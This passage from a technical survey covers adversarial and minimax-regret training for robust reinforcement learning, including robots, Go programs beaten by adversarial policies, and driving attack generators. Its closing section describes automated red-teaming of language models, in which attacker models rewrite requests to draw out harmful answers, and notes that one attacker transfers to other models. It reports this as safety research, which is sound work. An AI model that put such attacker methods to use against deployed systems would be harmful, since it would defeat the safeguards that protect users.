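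The game is still zero-sum, with regret as the adversary's payoff. If the lowest achievable worst-case regret is ρ, the equilibrium policy satisfies

J(π, θ) ≥ J\*(θ) − ρ for every θ in the set.

If the equilibrium policy's maximum regret over the adversary's set is ρ, its return in each environment in that set is at most ρ points below the best possible return. This does not guarantee a minimum return, because where even the best policy does badly, the equilibrium policy may do worse. Using regret also does not extend the guarantee to environments outside the set.

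The merging game shows how the choice of objective changes the policy:

| Objective | Ego car goes | Return if the other car drives normally | Return if it cuts in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-case return | 0% | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| KL penalty, τ = 2 | 30% | 7.20 | 2.80 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 50% | 8.00 | 2.00 |
| Highest average return in ordinary traffic | 100% | 10.00 | 0.00 |

Minimising regret does reduce caution, but here the car drives into the path of another car that cuts in 50% of the time. Yielding would have avoided every resulting collision.

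### Training with regret

Nobody knows J\*(θ) in a complicated environment, so Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent. In their method, PAIRED, an adversary builds an environment and two agents attempt it. The protagonist is the ego policy, and the antagonist is the adversary's ally. The adversary and the antagonist are rewarded with the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's, and the protagonist receives the negative of that difference. As with Huang and colleagues' regret term, an impossible environment gives the adversary no reward.

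"Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design" proves that the protagonist minimises worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist are jointly a best response to the protagonist. If each is only a best response on its own, the protagonist is guaranteed only to do at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly.

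In the PAIRED experiments, the adversary placed obstacles in a grid and the agents had to find a way to a goal. The trained protagonists then attempted layouts that people had designed. In one layout, Labyrinth, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against a return-minimising adversary and 0% for agents trained on random layouts. In another, Maze, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the other two groups in none.

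In the PAIRED experiments, adversaries could also apply torques to the joints of a simulated hopper, with a limit that rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's own strength over 300 iterations. Once the return-minimising adversary reached full strength, the robot's return fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training. PAIRED's adversary was not rewarded for making the task impossible, and it kept the task solvable. The comparison shows the harm from a badly chosen set, but it did not test a return-minimising adversary with a well-chosen limit.

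Dennis and colleagues also prove that if some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, minimising regret gives such a policy. The proof assumes that every outcome is either a success or a failure, and that the gap in reward between the worst success and the best failure exceeds the spread of rewards within each class. A policy that fails in a solvable environment then has regret at least as large as the gap, while one that succeeds in every solvable environment has regret smaller than the gap.

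The theorem does not rule out failures by a policy that randomises, and the equilibrium of the regret game may require randomising. Suppose that in the merging game, going when the other car cuts in causes a collision and returns −10. The successes range from 4 to 10 and the only failure is −10, so the theorem's conditions hold for the two pure policies. Yield has a worst-case regret of 4 and Go has 14, so the rule selects Yield. But a policy that goes 22% of the time has a worst-case regret of only 3.1, which is better than Yield's, although it crashes in 22% of the episodes in which the other car cuts in. The theorem does not apply to this policy because its average return of 0.9 against a cut-in is neither a success nor a failure.

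*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies the same objective to another kind of failure, in which a policy remains competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal.

### When regret stops teaching

Regret can stay high even when the ego policy has nothing left to learn. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give the example of two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is at the left end of one and the right end of the other, and the agent earns 1 for reaching it and −1 for choosing the wrong end. The best it can do is guess, which leaves an average regret of 1 that training cannot remove.

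Suppose the adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, in which the agent earns between 0 and 0.9. Regret in these mazes cannot exceed 0.9, so at equilibrium the adversary always picks a T-maze. The agent may therefore never learn to solve an ordinary maze, even though its worst-case regret is as low as possible. Beukman and colleagues call this problem regret stagnation.

The merging game has the same feature, because the ego car cannot tell in advance whether the other car will cut in. Its worst-case regret cannot fall below 2. If the set also contained empty roads on which bad driving loses at most 1.5 points, how the car drives on them would not affect its worst-case regret.

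Beukman and colleagues fix this by solving a series of games. After the first equilibrium, they freeze the policy's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the environments the adversary used. They then remove those environments and minimise the worst-case regret over the rest without changing the frozen behaviour, and repeat until no environments remain. The final policy keeps the original cap on regret, and no round can raise the worst-case regret over the remaining environments.

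A new method, ReMiDi, was tested on a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. Rewards are ten times as large when the correct lever is hidden as when it is visible. Random guessing leaves a regret of about 19.7 when the lever is hidden, whereas even the worst policy has a regret of only 2 when it is visible. Standard regret training therefore concentrated on hidden levers, and its agents failed when the correct lever was visible. Agents trained with ReMiDi chose the visible lever every time and did as well as the standard agents when it was hidden.

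Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to produce regret that training cannot remove. They note that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because existing methods only estimate regret. Their own guarantees hold only at equilibrium, which training may not reach. ReMiDi also requires knowing which situations can arise in the environments it has already used.

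Maximising the worst-case return causes the same indifference. Once Yield has secured 4 in the merging game, conditions in which every reasonable policy earns more than 4 have no effect on the objective. In Beukman and colleagues' simulated walking tasks, the adversary could either disturb a robot's movements or set it an unrelated guessing task. On the two-legged walker, agents trained for worst-case return scored 148 without disturbances, compared with 126 for standard regret training and 344 for ReMiDi.

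A KL penalty removes this indifference in theory, because the Gibbs adversary gives some probability to every condition the reference allows. An equilibrium ego policy must therefore respond well to ordinary conditions too, if it can recognise them. But at low temperatures the probability of those conditions is too small to matter. With τ = 0.1, if the ego policy earns 6 points more in one condition than in another, the Gibbs adversary reduces the odds of the first relative to the second by a factor of e⁶⁰, so in practice the policy would never meet the first in training.

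## How trained policies perform in conditions they were not trained on

A saddle-point guarantee covers only some unseen conditions, and it assumes that training came close to an equilibrium. The most direct experiments replace the opponent but keep the rules of the game. Others change the robot's physics, the source of the attacks or the traffic.

### New opponents under the same rules

An equilibrium policy would earn at least the value of the game against adversaries from any training run. In 2020 Vinitsky and colleagues tested this on simulated robots by training from different random seeds and swapping the adversaries between runs. Each adversary could add up to 0.25 to motor commands that ranged from −1 to 1.

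Policies trained against one adversary earned high returns against it and far lower returns against adversaries from other runs. Since the new adversaries obeyed the same rules, the high training returns were not guaranteed minimums. Policies trained against three adversaries still performed well against the new ones.

The second result is weaker evidence than the first. The swapped adversaries had never trained against the policies they met, and each score was an average over three of them, which could hide a single effective adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues also acknowledge that the three adversaries may have been weaker.

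Tang, Tan and Harada (2020), in *Learning Agile Locomotion via Adversarial Training*, found a similar difference in a game of chase. A simulated four-legged robot learned to catch a simpler one that first stood still and then tried to escape. After each of the first two rounds of training, eight new evaders learned to escape the current chaser. Four joined the chaser's training opponents, and the other four were reserved for testing.

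The final chaser caught the eight held-out evaders in 98% of episodes. A chaser trained against a single evader did so in 51%, and the best of three chasers trained on targets that did not try to escape did so in 30%. The single evader had specialised in a sideways dodge. The chaser trained against it could beat the dodge by running fast, so that chaser never learned to turn sharply.

However, no evader had trained against the final chaser, and the reserved evaders came from the same batches as the ensemble's training opponents. The 98% therefore measures how well the chaser handled variations on familiar tactics. The game was also not zero-sum, because when Tang and colleagues gave the evader the negative of the chaser's reward, it learned to run into the chaser and end the episode early. They rewarded the evader for distance instead.

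### Opponents trained against the finished policy

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) ran a harder test on policies that other researchers had trained by self-play, in which two learners practise against each other and against older versions of their opponents. They froze each policy and trained a new opponent against it, using less than 3% as many time steps as the original training.

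In You-Shall-Not-Pass, the runner-and-blocker game that Guo and colleagues also used, the ordinary blocker won 47% of games against the runner. The new blocker won 86% without ever standing up. The runner and its ordinary blocker were therefore not at a saddle point, because at a saddle point no blocker could have won more than 47% against that runner.

The new blocker won by affecting what the runner observed. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against the new blocker but lost 78% against the ordinary one. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so strange behaviour alone did not cause the failure.

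Retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker cut that blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to beat the ordinary blocker. Training against both blockers mostly prevented this, though the ordinary blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48%. Gleave and colleagues then trained further blockers against both retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first adversarial blocker had. They had to physically trip the runner, so retraining may have removed one kind of weakness but left another.

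### Go

Those runners were not especially capable, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. But *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained attackers that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in more than 97% of games while KataGo searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level. These attackers lost to human amateurs, and training them took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

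Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developer had made the first by adding positions from the known attack to the program's training games. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds of alternating training between a defender and an attacker. For the third, they built a program on a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer. They then trained or adapted attackers for each defended program. The table measures search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before a move.

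| Defended program | Attacker | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New kind of attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Adapted from the known attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Adapted again | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | The same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
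| Vision transformer | Adapted from the known attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked against the attacks used in training. KataGo stopped losing to the original attacker, and the nine-round defender lost only a few per cent of games to the attackers it had already played. But the new attacker that beat the nine-round defender at 512 visits needed less than 5% of the defender's computation. Most of the successful attacks were variants of the original one, which exploits the programs' misjudgement of ring-shaped groups of stones. Human players find these variants about equally easy to defend against.

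Go is a finite zero-sum game in which both players see everything, so it has an equilibrium in which neither player randomises. If the players take each colour equally often, an equilibrium player scores at least half the points against any opponent. A policy that loses 91% of its games to the attacker is therefore not playing an equilibrium strategy. Losing 42% is compatible with equilibrium, but it is a poor result against an attacker whose strategy is otherwise so weak.

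The nine-round defender failed because the rounds covered too few of the possible attacks. Defenders generally beat every earlier attacker, and attackers beat every earlier defender, so both sides retained what they had learned and did not cycle as players do in matching pennies. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defender, and Tseng and colleagues suggest attack algorithms that need less computation as one remedy. Another is Policy Space Response Oracles, the version of double oracle that Liang and colleagues used for robots.

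### Changed mass and friction

A robot with a heavier body or slippery feet may face dynamics that no adversary in its training game could have produced. The usual alternative to a learned adversary is domain randomisation, in which the designer picks a range for each physical property and the simulator draws new values from those ranges in every episode.

Vinitsky and colleagues compared the two on three simulated robots. Domain randomisation varied the mass of the torso and the friction of the whole body. The final test set friction separately for different body parts, to the highest or lowest value in the same range. These are the average returns over eight such tests and ten training seeds:

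| Training | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Domain randomisation | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Three adversaries beat one on every robot, but the difference was large only for the hopper. On the ant, five adversaries did no better than one. On the hopper, returns rose up to three adversaries and then generally declined. The total amount of experience was fixed, so each additional adversary left less for the others.

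Training against a single adversary nearly doubled the hopper's return in this test, but lowered it by 7% in an earlier test that changed the torso's mass and the friction of the whole body. Pinto and colleagues found more consistent benefits in 2017. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because Pinto's adversary pushed on carefully chosen parts of the body, whereas theirs altered the motor commands.

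Domain randomisation was the best method on two robots and by far the worst on the half-cheetah. The half-cheetah policy had trained on friction between 0.1 and 0.9 times the normal value, and it learned to do well on slippery ground at the expense of all other conditions. With a range of 0.5 to 1.5, domain randomisation became the most robust method on that robot too. So the designer's choice of range mattered more than the choice between random variation and an adversary.

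Vinitsky and colleagues chose the training settings by testing policies under altered mass and friction. This gave the adversarial method a slight advantage in the comparison, through some indirect information about those changes, but domain randomisation had a larger advantage because it trained directly on the ranges of mass and friction.

These experiments used simulated robots, as did Reddi and colleagues' tests of QARL, which raised returns under altered conditions by 49%. They show how policies perform in a different simulation, which may be easier to handle than a real robot.

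### Attacks from other generators

In driving, researchers can replace the program that generates the attacks. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* tests policies on 100 recorded road scenes absent from the 400 used for training. One test setting replays the recorded traffic. The others replace one vehicle's path with an attack from one of four generators:

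- **ADV-0** selects trajectories that lower the ego policy's estimated return.
- **CAT** selects trajectories that are likely to hit the ego car, from the same pretrained traffic model.
- **SAGE** adjusts a traffic model to balance hostility against realism.
- **Heuristic** bends another car's path across the ego car's by a hand-written rule.

The crash rates below average over six reinforcement-learning algorithms with five seeds each:

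| Training | Recorded traffic | ADV-0 | CAT | SAGE | Heuristic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 28.9% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 21.7% | 24.0% |
| ADV-0, generator never updated | 16.7% | 31.7% | 29.9% | 27.0% | 23.9% | 25.8% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 33.2% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 27.9% |
| Heuristic | 20.1% | 33.1% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 27.9% | 28.7% |
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9% | 37.4% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 31.0% | 32.0% |

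ADV-0's policies crashed least in every setting. They handled CAT's attacks better than CAT's own policies did, and heuristic attacks better than policies trained on those attacks. Leaving ADV-0's own attacks out of the average crash rate barely changes the comparison. It falls to 22.8% for ADV-0's policies and 30.7% for policies trained on recorded traffic.

None of the methods trained against SAGE, so it is the clearest test of how they handle an unfamiliar attacker. Updating the generator reduced crashes against SAGE by only 0.7 percentage points, well within the variation between seeds. Most of ADV-0's advantage over CAT in this test comes from selecting attacks by the ego policy's total return instead of by the chance of a collision.

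With only 100 scenes, a crash rate near 24% has a sampling error of about 4 points, which the reported variation between seeds does not include. Because all methods were tested on the same scenes, the differences between their crash rates are probably more reliable than the individual rates.

A separate cross-play test pairs policies with attackers trained to different degrees. The entries are the ego policy's average return:

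| Ego policy | Pretrained generator | Updated generator |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without generator updates | 41.0 | 39.0 |
| Trained with generator updates | 44.6 | 43.5 |

Updating the generator made the attacks stronger. Policies trained with the updates lost 2.5% of their return to the attacks, compared with 4.9% for policies trained without them. The returns in the left column match those in the ADV-0 setting of the main comparison, so that comparison seems to have used the weaker, pretrained generator. Neither test included training a new attacker against the frozen final policy, the step that revealed the weaknesses of the runners and the Go programs.

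ADV-0's policies earn their lowest return, 43.5, against the updated generator. This is little evidence of an equilibrium, at which a policy's own adversary should be among its most damaging opponents. Policies trained on recorded traffic alone also earned their lowest return against ADV-0's attacks, so the result may only mean that ADV-0 produces the strongest attacks.

More surprisingly, ADV-0's policies earned 49.6 in recorded traffic, compared with 42.9 for policies trained only on recorded traffic. An equilibrium policy cannot beat the best possible policy for recorded traffic in those conditions, so the policies trained only on it must have been well short of the best. With 400 training scenes, they had probably learned some details of those scenes that did not carry over to the test. Attacks add variety to each scene, and the gap between training and test performance narrowed when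 ADV-0 updated its generator.

ADV-0 also improved two motion planners, which are networks that propose a path for a separate controller to follow. Further training with ADV-0 reduced the crash rate from 35.7% to 26.3% for PlanTF and from 39.6% to 30.5% for SMART. These comparisons did not include planners given the same amount of extra training in ordinary traffic.

### Rare events from real traffic

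Generated attacks may differ from real dangers, so the ADV-0 paper also searched 500 further recordings for rare events. It selected close calls, hard braking and unusual patterns of movement. The other cars either repeated their recorded paths or followed a standard model of drivers who react. A near miss means that the ego car came within one second of a collision, or within half a metre of another object, without hitting it:

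| Training | Near misses, reacting traffic | Near misses, recorded paths | Average shortest time to collision, recorded paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 63% | 61% | 1.53 s |
| CAT | 83% | 75% | 1.42 s |
| Heuristic | 74% | 69% | 1.60 s |
| Recorded traffic only | 90% | 85% | 0.98 s |

ADV-0 had the fewest near misses and drove more smoothly. Heuristic training did better on the shortest time to collision when the other cars followed their recorded paths, but only because of scenes in which two cars cross the same spot within a second of each other. These scenes make up 3.4% of the 500 recordings, or about 17, and the results in them varied widely between seeds.

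Collisions don't count as near misses, so a policy could reduce its near misses by crashing more often. The published results for these scenes don't include crash rates. The lower crash rates in the other tests make that explanation unlikely for ADV-0, but the test on real events does not rule it out.

All of the driving experiments, including the tests on real events, used one simulator, MetaDrive. The road layouts and recorded paths were real, but the ego car's movements, sensors and collisions were simulated. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* does not include a comparison with the kind of adversary Pinto and colleagues used, because training one from scratch on whole trajectories failed to converge in preliminary experiments.

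### Language models

Researchers have also applied the same idea to the safety training of language models. An attacker model rewrites a request, and a defender model should answer if the original request was harmless and decline helpfully if it was harmful. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, a method in which a single model plays both roles in a zero-sum game.

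At an exact equilibrium of such a game, if the game's value were the highest possible reward, the defender would respond correctly to every prompt the attacker was allowed to write. A KL penalty on the attacker weakens this guarantee considerably, because any particular long prompt is very improbable under the reference model. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, or word pieces, and the reference model gives each a probability of one in ten. An attacker that always writes this prompt has a KL divergence of about 230 nats from the reference model. Even at a temperature of 0.01, the penalty lowers the guaranteed reward on this prompt by 2.3, which is more than the full range of rewards if they lie between 0 and 1.

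In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) reject Self-RedTeam's shared model and its zero-sum reward. They use separate models for the attacker and defender because a model that can write harmful attacks is unsafe to deploy as a defender. They argue that a zero-sum reward makes the attacker's task too easy, since it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. Their attacker earns reward only if the defender treats a harmful request as harmless or a harmless request as harmful.

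They trained defenders from two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They report that these defenders achieved state-of-the-art results on HarmBench, a standard test of responses to harmful requests, and resisted attacks tailored to them better than earlier defended models did. The defenders' general usefulness stayed the same or improved. The trained attacker also worked against models it had not trained with, which makes it useful for testing other systems.

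These gains have no saddle-point guarantee because the game is no longer zero-sum. For example, the attacker has no incentive to look for prompts that produce gibberish, so the defender may remain vulnerable to them. The method also covers only natural-language attacks, and Paulus and colleagues leave other kinds to separate filters.

They argue that their game has a unique equilibrium. They treat the defender's best response to each prompt as independent of the attacker's policy, which is correct if the prompt reveals whether the original request was harmful. But an attacker might turn a harmful request and a harmless one into the same ambiguous prompt. The defender should decline that prompt if nine in ten of its uses are harmful, and answer it if only one in ten is. Its best response then depends on the attacker's policy, so uniqueness needs a different proof. The experimental results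 do not rely on uniqueness.

### Which results the guarantees predict

The guarantees apply most directly to the swapped adversaries, the new blockers and the Go attackers, because all of them followed the rules of the game in which the defending policy had trained. An equilibrium policy would have kept its guaranteed return against each of them, so the failures show that training had stopped far from an equilibrium, even when training returns were high or the program was superhuman.

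The policies trained against several adversaries performed as the theory predicts for policies near an equilibrium. So did ADV-0's policies when tested against CAT, whose attacks come from the same traffic model. But the opponents in these tests had not trained against the final policies, so the results give no useful upper bound on exploitability.

The equilibrium's guarantees do not cover the better returns under changed friction, on new roads and in rare recorded events, or ADV-0's improvement in ordinary traffic. More varied training experience is a plausible explanation for all of these gains. Domain randomisation supports this explanation because it succeeded on two of Vinitsky and colleagues' three robots without using an adversary or solving for an equilibrium.

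Reddi and colleagues tested the same policies against newly trained adversaries and under altered physics. The game's guarantee covers only the first case, yet QARL's gain there was just 4%, far smaller than its gain under altered physics.
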